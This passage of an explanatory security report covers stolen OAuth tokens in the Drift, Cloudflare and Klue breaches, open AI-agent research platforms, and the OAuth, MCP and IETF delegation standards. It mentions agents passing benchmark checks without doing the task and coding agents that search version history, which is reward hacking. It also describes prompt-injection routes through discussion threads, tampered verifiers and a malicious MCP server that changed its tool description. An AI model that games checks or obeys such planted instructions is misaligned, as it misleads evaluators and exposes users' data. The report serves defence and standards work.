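1. From March to June 2025, the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stored its code. They downloaded code, searched it for secrets and added a guest user.
2. They got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the tokens for customers' accounts.
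3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. They searched the exported data for more credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys.

The tokens were valid, so the thieves did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the thieves entered its GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in its cloud systems. It is also unclear who the thieves were. A Telegram channel using the names of well-known hacking groups claimed responsibility for the theft, but Google's Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was no compelling evidence linking any known group to it.

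### Three minutes in Cloudflare's support records

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services to websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. Visitors to its website could contact the company through Drift. On 12 August, the thieves logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of data there. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept.

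On 17 August, the attackers exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, starting at 11:11:56. Twenty-four seconds after finishing, they deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

Customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The customers who had pasted the tokens may never have heard of Drift.

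Gainsight, which also connects to Salesforce, was among the victims of the Drift break-in. In autumn 2025, thieves broke into Gainsight and used its tokens to reach more than 200 Salesforce customers. In Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), the security executive Denis Calderone compares the two break-ins to Russian nesting dolls, suggesting that the first led to the second. That is plausible, since the Drift thieves were looking for credentials, but Gainsight's losses in the first theft don't prove it.

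### Cancelling the stolen tokens

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. The thieves had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier. In its notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but, as Krebs on Security points out, didn't mention that tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim.

Salesloft also said at first that the incident didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) corrected this on 28 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as stolen. The software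 company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

Salesloft could revoke all its customers' OAuth tokens by changing the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. It couldn't revoke API keys this way, so it asked customers who used them to cancel each one with the service that had issued it. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September.

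A similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors and also stored OAuth tokens for their accounts. The thieves got in with a credential that Klue had made for a prototype and never deleted. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), unusual activity began on 11 June, and Klue had revoked all its customers' OAuth credentials by 13 June. By then the thieves had already copied business records, and they soon began sending extortion emails. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists nine services for which Klue held tokens, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive.

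### Two kinds of stored credential

| | Moltbook | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How outsiders got in | The developers left the database open | Thieves broke in over several months |
| Main credentials at risk | Moltbook's own keys for its agents | Tokens for customers' accounts at other companies |
| Known use by outsiders | Security researchers' tests | Data theft from many customers |
| Who could cancel the credentials | Moltbook | Salesloft and the other services, or the customer for API keys |

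An agent's Moltbook key worked only on Moltbook, so Moltbook could make the leaked keys useless by resetting them. The tokens stolen from Drift opened systems that Salesloft didn't run, and no single company could see everything the thieves did with them. The OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages also gave access to another company's systems, so Moltbook couldn't cancel them.

### Which safeguards would have helped

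Kirk recommends giving agents short-lived tokens from an intermediary instead of permanent keys. If Moltbook's keys had expired after an hour, a stolen list of them would soon have stopped working. But while the database was open, an attacker could have downloaded a new list every hour, or changed posts without any agent's key.

Short-lived access tokens wouldn't have kept the Drift attackers out, because they also stole refresh tokens and could have renewed their access. They also exported Cloudflare's data so quickly that a five-minute token would have been enough. Short-lived tokens that couldn't be renewed would have made the preceding days of exploration much harder. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers were in its records for about four and a half days, so a weekly change might have interrupted them or come too late.

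**Narrow scopes.** Row-level rules limit what a database key can access, just as scopes limit what a token can access. With the right rules, Moltbook's public key would have shown visitors only the public posts, which would have prevented almost the whole leak. The rules wouldn't have protected secrets that agents posted publicly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook's public posts and comments and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, though some may be false matches.

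Cloudflare's token for the Drift chatbot allowed it to read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. If the token had only allowed Drift to add new leads, the thieves could not have used it to get the cases or the 104 API tokens in them. Customers who wanted the chatbot to look up existing records would have had to grant it wider access, and the thieves could have taken whatever that access covered.

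A token can be bound to its holder with a key pair. If each agent had logged in this way and Moltbook had stored only the public keys, nobody could have used the database to log in as an agent. An attacker could still have edited the agents' posts directly.

For Drift, the benefit would have depended on where Salesloft kept the secret keys. The thieves copied tokens and also secrets from its software settings, so they would probably have copied any keys stored in the same place. Special hardware can prevent keys from being copied, but an intruder who controlled Drift's servers might still have used the keys there.

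A simpler restriction did stop the thieves at Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that they tried a Drift token on the company's Salesforce account, which rejected it because the request came from an unapproved internet address. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had put the same kind of limit on its command keys after the supercomputer break-ins of 2020. Okta sells login products and so has an interest in this story, but the safeguard was a Salesforce feature.

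Few companies had set up these limits. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described the blocked attempts to CyberScoop, which reports that the limits take a lot of manual work and need every supplier's help. They would also fail against thieves who sent their requests from Drift's own servers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) claims only that when thieves hold tokens for hundreds of organisations, such controls make each theft harder and give defenders more time.

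Moltbook could have stored a hash of each agent's key instead of a readable copy, and compared it with the hash of whatever key an agent presented. A stranger who read the table would then have found only hashes, which can't be used to log in. This wouldn't have protected the private messages or the posts.

Drift couldn't have stored only hashes of its tokens, because it had to present the actual tokens to Salesforce. Its customers could instead have kept the tokens on their own systems, in a small program that accepted only a few kinds of request from Drift. A thief inside Drift could then have sent only those requests. But each of several hundred customers would have had to install and maintain the program, and much of Drift's appeal was that they didn't have to. Deleting old credentials takes far less work, and would have removed the attackers' way into Klue.

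### What a research platform would have in common with them

Suppose the property-prediction company has 300 university customers. To let its agent submit jobs at night, it stores a refresh token for each customer that gives access to the customer's computing allocation at one of several national laboratories. A thief who copied the tokens in a single break-in could use all 300 allocations, whereas the attackers of 2020 had to collect SSH keys machine by machine. The laboratories would see valid tokens from a known partner, as Salesforce did.

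The company couldn't easily avoid storing the tokens, but it could ask each laboratory to accept them only from the company's internet addresses and only for the stability calculation. It could also store them separately from its website and code. These measures would limit the damage from a break-in but not prevent it entirely.

Research platforms also hold many job scripts, shared notebooks, technical support requests and other free text in which people leave credentials. If agents read that text too, a platform needs to control who can change it as strictly as who can see it.

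Salesloft and the University of Bath struggled to warn everyone affected, and research platforms could too. In the chemist's case, the company would have to warn the laboratories and the universities, and some of the laboratories might not know which universities' work they were running.

*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* presents ClawdLab, a platform where agents do research together, as a response to the failures of OpenClaw and Moltbook.

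## Research platforms that any agent may join

The chemist's university has a contract with the property-prediction company, but on an open research platform her planner could build on results from agents whose owners it has no information about. Several such platforms appeared soon after Moltbook in early 2026, and three have published enough detail to compare.

ClawdLab sorts agents into small laboratories with fixed roles. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* also describes a looser companion site, Beach.science, whose front page listed 52 agents and 924 hypotheses that February. On Infinite, a site from Markus Buehler's group at MIT, agents post findings and vote on them. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes Infinite together with ScienceClaw, software that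 gives an agent more than 300 research tools.

The third, EinsteinArena, gives agents open mathematical problems and ranks their answers. Stanford University and the company Together AI launched it in March. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. Harvard's Zitnik Lab also opened a similar exchange for AI scientists in March, and introduces it in *Claw Institute* (2026).

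### Getting an account

Websites usually keep out automated accounts with puzzles that only people can solve. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that these are useless when the users are bots. The group runs agents on Moltbook and reports a serious spam problem there.

EinsteinArena lets an agent's owner stay anonymous, but each new agent must solve a computational puzzle before it can take part. The server sends the agent a random value, and the agent has to find a number that, combined with this value, produces a hash starting with k zero bits. The agent can only find one by trial and error, which takes about 2^k attempts on average, but the server can check the answer with a single calculation. The agent then receives a bearer token for submitting solutions and posting messages.

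The site has no submission form for people, which Bianchi and colleagues say helps ensure that the results reflect what agents can do. But a person could send the same web requests by hand, as people did on Moltbook. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes one student who advised an agent called ClaudeExplorer while it wrote the code.

A new agent on Infinite must prove that it can use the tools it lists before it gets an API key. Infinite stores only a hash of the key, a precaution that Moltbook didn't take. The proof may be weak, however. In the sample registration in lamm-mit's *Infinite*, the guide to the platform's code, an agent searches PubMed, a free index of medical papers, and reports its own success. Wang and colleagues say the platform runs checks specific to each capability, but even a genuine PubMed result would show only that the agent can use a public website.

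In February, only the developers' own agents worked on ClawdLab. The developers planned to add signed claims and a filter for prompt injection before admitting others. Each agent's role limits what it may do, so a "scout" can only review literature and a "critic" can only criticise finished work. Agents reach outside services through ClawdLab's server, which keeps the access keys, so a misled agent can't leak them. But an intruder on the server might find all the keys in one place, as the Drift thieves did.

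### Building on a stranger's work

EinsteinArena publishes the best solutions so far, and agents discuss each problem in open threads. Its best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593. Agents improved on it in April 2026:

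1. An agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted 594 spheres that overlapped slightly, but far less than in earlier attempts.
2. Other agents adjusted this arrangement to reduce the overlap. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the official score with a formula that was easier to minimise, and cut the overlap to about 10^-50.
3. KawaiiCorgi noticed that many of the products describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers. It rounded them to exact values, which removed the overlap completely.
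4. The platform's team then had agents extend the arrangement, and reached 604 spheres by 11 April.

The open contest added one sphere to the record, and the work that the team then directed added ten more. This later work still depended on the rounding method from the contest.

By May, agents had beaten the previous best results on 11 of the platform's 15 problems, some by less than one part in a million. The operators' own agents set the new record on one of them, the Erdős minimum overlap problem. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 solutions to it and opened 37 discussion threads without beating that record.

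On Infinite, agents build on one another's work through records called artifacts. Each run of a tool creates an artifact with an identifier, a hash of the output and the identifiers of any earlier artifacts the run used. An agent can also list data it needs, and another agent with a suitable tool can respond. ScienceClaw ranks these requests, giving priority to those that many agents share and few have answered.

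In one of Wang and colleagues' studies, ten agents used 23 tools and produced 177 artifacts while looking for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that might bind to a receptor common in certain tumours. In another study, agents screened 212 ceramics and found seven that were light, stiff and stable. The two most promising, boron carbide and boron suboxide, were already well known, which suggests that the screening works but does not make them new discoveries.

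ClawdLab's published example is smaller. Its agents reviewed research on errors in protein databases. A "synthesizer" agent joined, combined two accepted reviews and posted a summary within five minutes.

### A result that a program can check

| Platform | What an agent contributes | Who or what checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EinsteinArena | A solution in a fixed data format | A public program, the verifier |
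| Infinite | A post with a hypothesis, method, findings and artifacts | Other agents, through votes, comments and citations |
| ClawdLab | A finished task with supporting evidence | An agent acting as principal investigator, using outside tools, followed by a vote |

A program can check a kissing arrangement completely. In three dimensions, one arrangement places the 12 outer spheres in the directions (±1, ±1, 0), (±1, 0, ±1) and (0, ±1, ±1). Each direction has a squared length of 2. Two spheres don't overlap if the dot product of their directions is at most half of that, or 1. For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1):

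(1 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 1

So these two spheres just touch. The program repeats the calculation for all 176,121 pairs of the 594 spheres, which still takes very little time.

Suppose an anonymous agent posts that one of the chemist's solvents survived 500 charging cycles in a battery, and attaches the voltage readings. A program can check that the file is complete, that its hash matches and that the voltages are physically possible, but not whether anyone built the battery. The chemist would have to repeat the test, which could take weeks, or trust whoever claims to have done it.

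An anonymous contributor can therefore do little harm to EinsteinArena's scores. If a thousand agents submit false arrangements, the verifier easily rejects them all. A thousand false battery results would take far more work to disprove than to invent. Infinite's hashes can show that an agent hasn't changed its data since registering them, but the full data stay on the agent's own machine and could have been false from the start.

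Some computed results are also hard to check. Infinite's agents proposed a peptide that got a better score from a protein language model than their starting point did. Anyone with that model could recalculate the score, but the score doesn't show that the peptide binds to the receptor. The agents hadn't simulated the binding, and Wang and colleagues say the findings should be used to generate hypotheses, not taken as definitive predictions.

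Automatic checking is only as reliable as the program that does it. EinsteinArena's first verifier for the kissing problem used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and can't reliably distinguish an overlap of 10^-50 from zero. The team had to rewrite the verifier overnight to use 80 digits. Bianchi and colleagues say they often had to strengthen verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors.

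Checks on software tasks have similar problems. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from tests of AI agents and found 323 (16%) in which a model could pass the check without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes coding agents that searched through a project's version history for information about its later state. ClawdLab's principal investigator has the added difficulty of choosing the right tool for each check.

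### What a correct answer can bring with it

EinsteinArena's verifier checks only the solution, but other agents also read the discussion. An attacker could post a valid arrangement there and advise them to install a program to improve it. The advice would be more convincing because the arrangement would pass every check.

The platform screens posts with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies unsafe content, but Bianchi and colleagues do not report testing whether it catches instructions aimed at other agents. Anyone who stole a successful agent's bearer token could also post such instructions under that agent's name.

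Agents may also download the verifiers and test solutions on their own machines, so they don't have to guess how the platform will score them. The platform runs its own copies in sandboxes isolated from its other systems, but each agent's owner has to arrange similar protection. An intruder who changed a verifier on the site, or the file of instructions that tells agents how to take part, could run code on many participants' computers. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher misled an agent in much this way by editing a document it already trusted.

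ScienceClaw agents read Infinite's feed every six hours and use it to decide what to study next. A person can also send an agent a "redirect", which puts a new question at the top of its list. If the chemist's planner worked this way, strangers could influence what it did while it held her access rights.

Accepting only data in a fixed format would keep hostile text away from the planner. For the kissing problem, little would be lost except the other agents' explanations. But to judge the result of a battery test, she would need the written method, which could contain a hostile instruction.

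### One person with many agents

In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to look like many independent people. Moltbook made this easy.

A user can run several agents without being dishonest, but it becomes a problem when other users count those agents as independent. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), by an EinsteinArena participant, describes a team of agents working on one problem. ScienceClaw includes a program that creates two to five agents for a topic and registers each one on Infinite.

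On EinsteinArena, extra accounts can't improve a false solution's score. One person could fill the lower places on a leaderboard with copies of the best public solution, but taking first place requires improving on the best score by a minimum amount. The discussions are easier to manipulate, since one person could use ten accounts to recommend the same unproductive approach.

The computing puzzle adds work for anyone creating extra accounts, but perhaps not much. If k were 20, one account would take about a million attempts and a thousand accounts about a billion, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. A harder puzzle would deter more attackers but also slow down honest newcomers.

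Votes matter more on Infinite, where they affect an agent's standing, or "karma". The guide limits each agent to one post every half hour and 200 votes a day, but twenty agents with one owner could cast 4,000 votes. The rules also reward posting itself. Each post earns 5 karma and adds 15 points to a separate reputation score, and an agent needs 200 karma and 1,000 reputation to become "trusted". With 67 posts, it would have:

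67 × 5 = 335 karma

67 × 15 = 1,005 reputation

An agent could publish 67 posts in 33 hours, though new agents also have a seven-day probation. Infinite penalises near-copies, but a language model can easily write that many different posts. A trusted agent may moderate discussions and create communities. If the live site follows the guide, an agent could therefore gain these powers without any upvotes from others, as long as they didn't downvote its posts.

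ClawdLab's developers argue that its structure resists Sybil attacks. Extra agents can do more research, but only the principal investigator can start a vote, and it is supposed to check the evidence first. The developers acknowledge that a dishonest principal investigator could accept unsupported work.

Their argument is weaker against someone who wants to block good work. A decision needs votes from at least half of a laboratory's active members, and abstentions don't count. Suppose a laboratory has four honest agents and one person adds six more. If the six abstain, the other four fall one vote short of the required five. If the six vote no, they outvote the four. They could also delay a vote by filing one criticism after another, since the laboratory has to resolve each one first. Vetting new members would help, but would make the platform less open.

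None of the three platforms has published a test of its defences against fake accounts. ClawdLab's developers say they had not tested theirs with outside agents or hostile inputs. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on AI systems for machine-learning research, reports that ClawdLab's site now emphasises cryptographically auditable logs. Such logs could show which account did what, but not whether two accounts have the same owner.

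Cryptographic identity schemes such as SAGA could tie each account to an owner who can be held responsible. EinsteinArena needs this least because a program checks its results, and requiring it might drive away contributors who prefer to stay anonymous. Infinite would benefit more, since its readers rely on votes and reputation to decide which findings to trust.

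## Standards for delegated authority: OAuth, MCP, IETF and NIST

An agent may act for someone other than its owner. When the property agent asks the national laboratory to run twelve jobs on the chemist's allocation, the laboratory needs to know that the authority is hers and that the company's agent is using it. If the token identifies only the company, the laboratory cannot find her allocation, and if it identifies only the chemist, the laboratory cannot tell the company's software from the chemist herself.

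*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent impersonates the chemist when its token identifies only her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the chemist and the agent acting for her.

### Three tokens for twelve jobs

A login server can put this information in a signed token with named fields. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the chemist, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent acting for her. The `aud` (audience) field identifies the intended recipient, and the `scope` field lists what the token permits.

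Suppose all three organisations trust one login server, as many research services trust Globus Auth. The chemist has 100 node-hours at the laboratory, each an hour's use of one of the computers (nodes) that make up a supercomputer.

1. The chemist logs in and starts the planner, which receives token 1. It covers all 100 node-hours.
2. The planner sends the login server token 1 and a token that identifies the planner itself, and asks for a new token to give to the property agent. It doesn't yet know how many molecules will need a simulation, so it asks for 25 node-hours and receives token 2.
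3. The property agent finds its twelve difficult molecules. Each job needs one node for 50 minutes, so it needs 12 × 50 / 60 = 10 node-hours. It trades token 2 for token 3 in the same way.
4. The property agent sends token 3 to the simulation agent along with the jobs.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Chemist | Chemist | Chemist |
| Current actor | None | Planner | Property agent |
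| Earlier actor | None | None | Planner |
| Recipient | Planner | Property agent | Simulation agent |
| Limit | 100 node-hours | 25 node-hours | 10 node-hours |

Without its issuer, expiry time and signature, token 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "chemist@university.example",
  "aud": "https://simulation.lab.example",
  "scope": "stability-jobs:10-node-hours",
  "act": {
    "sub": "property-agent.company.example",
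    "act": { "sub": "planner.university.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` entry identifies the current actor, and the entry inside it identifies the previous one. If the simulation agent exchanged token 3 for one that the supercomputer's job queue accepts, the simulation agent's name would go in the outer entry and the other two names would each move one level in.

The standard does not require a new token to have a narrower scope than the old one. Jones suggests using narrow scopes and short lifetimes, but each login server decides what to issue. The old token also normally remains valid after an exchange. The property agent could therefore exchange token 2 five times and collect 50 node-hours, although token 2 allowed only 25. To prevent this, the login server or the laboratory would have to keep a running total.

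The login server can also control who takes part through an optional field, `may_act`, which names a party that may become the next actor. If token 2 named the property agent in this field, the server could refuse exchange requests from any other agent. The server also needs to make agents log in before an exchange, because otherwise anyone who stole a token could trade it for new ones.

### What the laboratory can check

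Before it accepts the jobs, the laboratory can check that:

- a login server it trusts signed token 3, and the token has not expired
- its own simulation agent is the recipient
- the chemist has at least 10 node-hours left
- it accepts jobs from the property agent
- the jobs are stability calculations and fit the limit.

The token also contains the planner's name, but only for information. The standard forbids the laboratory to consider earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. If the laboratory learned that someone had hijacked the planner, it would have to block the chemist or the property agent, or ask the login server to stop exchanging the planner's tokens.

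None of these checks can show why an agent made a request. Token 3 would look the same if a hostile line in a data file had misled the property agent into choosing the wrong twelve molecules, or if the company planned to sell the results. Either way, the limit stops the request from using more than 10 node-hours.

If the chemist cancels token 1, tokens 2 and 3 may still work, because the standard does not require login servers to link them. Short lifetimes reduce this problem. The new token in one of Jones's examples lasts a minute, which is long enough to submit twelve jobs, but the property agent would need another token to collect the results the next morning.

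### Trading tokens between login servers

The university, the company and the laboratory may each have their own login server. A draft from the IETF's OAuth working group covers this case. The agent trades its token for a signed grant, which it presents to the login server in the other trust domain. That server checks the grant and issues its own token.

The draft could spare the chemist a second login, but staff at the two organisations would first have to set up the laboratory's server to trust the server that signed the grant, and agree on how to identify her.

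### Tokens that work in only one place

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) defines how an agent can request a token that works only at a particular service. The agent puts the service's web address in the `resource` parameter of its token request. The login server then writes a matching audience (the intended recipient) into the token, and other services reject the token.

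Limiting a token to a named recipient stops a dishonest recipient from reusing it elsewhere. If the planner sent the company a token that also worked at the laboratory's data archive, the company could read the chemist's files there. A token that names only the property agent would not work at the archive.

Campbell and colleagues advise naming one recipient per token, because any recipient of a shared token can use it at the others. A shared token also grants each permission at every service that supports it. The chemist may have wanted only to submit jobs to the queue and read their status there, but a token for both the job queue and the archive, with the scopes "submit" and "read", would also let its holder read the archive.

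If a service keeps each customer's data under a separate path, the address in the token should include that path, so that one customer can't use the token to open another's data.

Audience restriction doesn't fully protect against stolen refresh tokens. An access token may work at only one service, but the refresh token used to obtain it covers everything the chemist originally approved. A thief who took refresh tokens, as the Drift attackers did, could use them to request access tokens for each approved service.

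The login server may also ignore the `resource` parameter without the agent noticing. The individual IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) describes an attack in which an agent sends a token issued this way to a hostile service, which then uses it elsewhere. The draft proposes that the login server tell the agent which service the token is for when issuing it.

### Tokens that work for only one holder

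Audience restriction doesn't help if a thief copies token 3 from a log and uses it at the laboratory, where it is valid. Proof of possession defends against this by tying a token to a secret key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes one method.

1. The property agent makes a key pair and proves to the login server that it holds the private key.
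2. The login server ties the new token to the matching public key.
3. For every request, the agent signs a fresh proof. It contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The laboratory checks the signature, compares the key with the one tied to the token, and checks that the other details match the request.

The thief has the token but can't sign a proof. A copied proof is of little use, because it works only briefly and only for the same type of request to the same address. The laboratory can also reject any proof whose identifier it has already seen.

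The proof shows that the property agent contacted the job service, but it does not cover the contents of the request, such as which molecules the agent submitted. Those contents depend on the encrypted connection for protection. An intruder who can run code inside the agent can also make it sign proofs, and Fett and colleagues see no practical defence against this within DPoP. To defend against an intruder who prepares proofs with future dates and takes them away, they say the laboratory can require each proof to include a recent random value that it has supplied.

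| Attack | Audience restriction | DPoP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company uses the planner's token at another service | Stops it | Stops it, because the company lacks the planner's key |
| A thief copies token 3 and uses it at the laboratory | No effect | Stops it |
| An intruder takes control of the property agent | Limits where the token works | No effect while the intruder can use the key |
| A hostile message misleads the property agent | Limits where the token works | No effect |

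Fett and colleagues consider keys the more robust and straightforward defence, and say audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many organisations. But the agent, the login server and the service must all support keys, and someone has to protect the keys. An organisation can use both defences, which makes sense for a supercomputer.

### MCP's rules for tokens

The Model Context Protocol requires audience restriction but not DPoP. Its current revision, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

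Suppose the laboratory puts an MCP server in front of its job queue so that the property agent can call it as a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes login optional. If the laboratory adopts the protocol's login rules, these requirements apply:

- The property agent must name the MCP server when it requests a token, even if the login server ignores the name.
- It must attach the token to every request.
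- The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other service.
- The MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules use bearer tokens, and their list of underlying standards includes neither token exchange nor DPoP. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them.

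The ban on passing tokens along matters most in a delegation chain. If the MCP server forwarded the property agent's token to the job queue, the queue would have to accept tokens meant for a different service. Anyone with such a token could then go straight to the queue and bypass the MCP server's checks, such as request limits. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) gives this reason, and adds that the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart when they use tokens meant for another service.

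The MCP server must instead get a separate token for the queue. With token exchange, that token could still identify the chemist. If the server used its own account, the queue's records would show only the server.

Developers often choose a fixed account because it is easier. *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025), an engineer's blog post from November, showed that the official MCP servers for GitHub, Grafana and Stripe each took a fixed token or key at start-up, so everyone who used the same running copy shared one identity. The post attributes this to the ban on forwarding tokens and the lack of a standard way to pass a user's identity to the next service. That explanation is too strong, since the token exchange standard was already five years old, but MCP's rules did not call for its use and still don't.

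MCP also lets an agent gain permissions during a task. If the property agent can only read results and tries to submit a job, the server can reply with the scope required. The agent should then request a token that covers both actions. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a way to support long tasks whose needs change. The agent doesn't have to request every permission at the start, but by the end of a long task it may hold a token with far broader permissions than its current step needs.

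The July revision also removed sessions, which tied a series of calls together. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server can instead give the client a handle, an identifier that the client sends back with later calls. Attackers can no longer steal a session identifier, but the server has to check who may use each handle, just as an A2A agent has to check who may use a context.

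### The NSA's advice on MCP

The US National Security Agency concludes in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that MCP spread faster than its security developed. Many MCP servers have no login, and those that have one often can't give users different permissions, such as letting one read and another delete.

Its examples include GitHub's MCP server. Users gave the server access to all their public and private code projects, so a misled tool could copy private material into a public project. A research group would face the same danger if one token let its planner read unpublished results and write to a public archive.

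Approving a server once is also weak protection, because the server can change later. In a demonstration involving WhatsApp, a malicious server had a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description caused the user's software to reveal WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. This could happen even if both connections had valid tokens.

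The NSA advises organisations to:

- sign individual messages and give them an expiry time
- log every tool call, with its settings and the identities involved
- run MCP servers locally when they handle private data
- restrict the outside addresses that MCP software can contact.

Signed messages would protect the job descriptions that DPoP does not cover, but the company and the laboratory would have to agree on a format, because MCP does not supply one. Outgoing restrictions are easier, since the university can set them up without its partners' help.

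The guidance, which refers to the November 2025 revision, warns that a thief could hijack sessions, but the July revision removed them. Login remains optional, though the current rules require login servers to keep replacing the refresh tokens of programs that can't store a secret securely, such as those on a user's own computer.

The 2026 science roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cites national-security guidance warning that agents often put tool descriptions, instructions and data into one shared context. This makes it harder to separate trusted from untrusted material and can carry information from one task into another. Better access tokens do not help, because the mixing happens after the agent has logged in.

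### NIST's initiative and the drafts on delegation

In February 2026, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) was at the consultation stage and had not produced a technical standard that the laboratory could adopt. NIST planned to support industry standards through voluntary guidelines, work with developers of open protocols, and do its own research on ag
identity and security. It had asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. The National Science Foundation was to fund security work on open-source software, including agent protocols.

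The IETF's drafts are more specific. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that OAuth already has the necessary parts but no consistent way to combine them, so organisations invent their own conventions. The draft gives three fields separate meanings. In token 3, `client_id` would identify the company's registered software, `sub` the chemist, and the `sub` inside `act` the agent using her authority. Another field would show what kind of entity each one is, so the laboratory could apply different rules to people and agents.

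Other drafts deal with recording the chain of agents through which authority is delegated. IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and check the path through several agents, and mentions MCP and A2A as settings where this matters. A closely related draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), proposes six versions of the record. Some would disclose the full chain, and others only part of it or only the current actor. The company could then choose a version that hid a subcontractor from the laboratory, but the laboratory would know less if something went wrong.

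*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, explains why the record may need stronger protection. Someone with two genuine tokens might combine the tokens' actor entries into a chain that never existed, because the entries aren't individually signed. The attacker couldn't edit token 3 itself, since the login server's signature covers all of it. The danger is greater if a login server copies earlier entries from elsewhere without checking them. The write-up says OIDC-A 1.0, a proposal to extend OpenID Connect to agents, has the same weakness.

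| Document | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RFC 8693, token exchange | Identifies the subject and the actor | Finished standard, 2020 |
| RFC 8707, resource indicators | Limits where a token works | Finished standard, 2020 |
| RFC 9449, DPoP | Ties a token to a key | Finished standard |
| MCP authorisation | Sets login rules for tools | Current project rules, July 2026 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates the core of OAuth | IETF draft |
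| Grants between trust domains | Links separate login servers | Working-group draft |
| Actor profile | Fixes the meaning of identity fields | Individual draft, due to lapse in November 2026 unless renewed |
| Verifiable actor chains | Preserves and checks the agents' path | Individual draft, due to lapse on 17 December 2026 unless renewed |
| OIDC-A 1.0 | Extends OpenID Connect to agents | Proposal |

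The MCP rules now in force require login servers to follow OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. The rules refer to a particular version of the draft, so developers can build on that version now, but may have to change their software if the final text differs.

### Whether agents need a new identity layer

The reasons for keeping OAuth are mainly practical. The organisations already run login servers, and a second identity system would give attackers another target. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that OAuth deployments were often designed for short visits by people, while agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems. To address this, MCP clarified how agents should renew tokens and ask for wider permissions within OAuth. The drafts by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues also keep OAuth's fields and add rules for using them.

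The opposing argument is that too much in these standards is optional or missing. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A loses the chemist's identity between agents, and token exchange fixes this only if every organisation in the chain supports it. Even then, the token identifies an agent by name, and the company could replace the model behind that name overnight.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues therefore want trust to be established below the application level, with cryptographic identities for models as well as agents. They also propose hardware that can prove which software it is running. The laboratory could then confirm that the company was still using an approved version of its agent. This would detect a secret replacement, but the approved version could still follow a malicious instruction in a data file.

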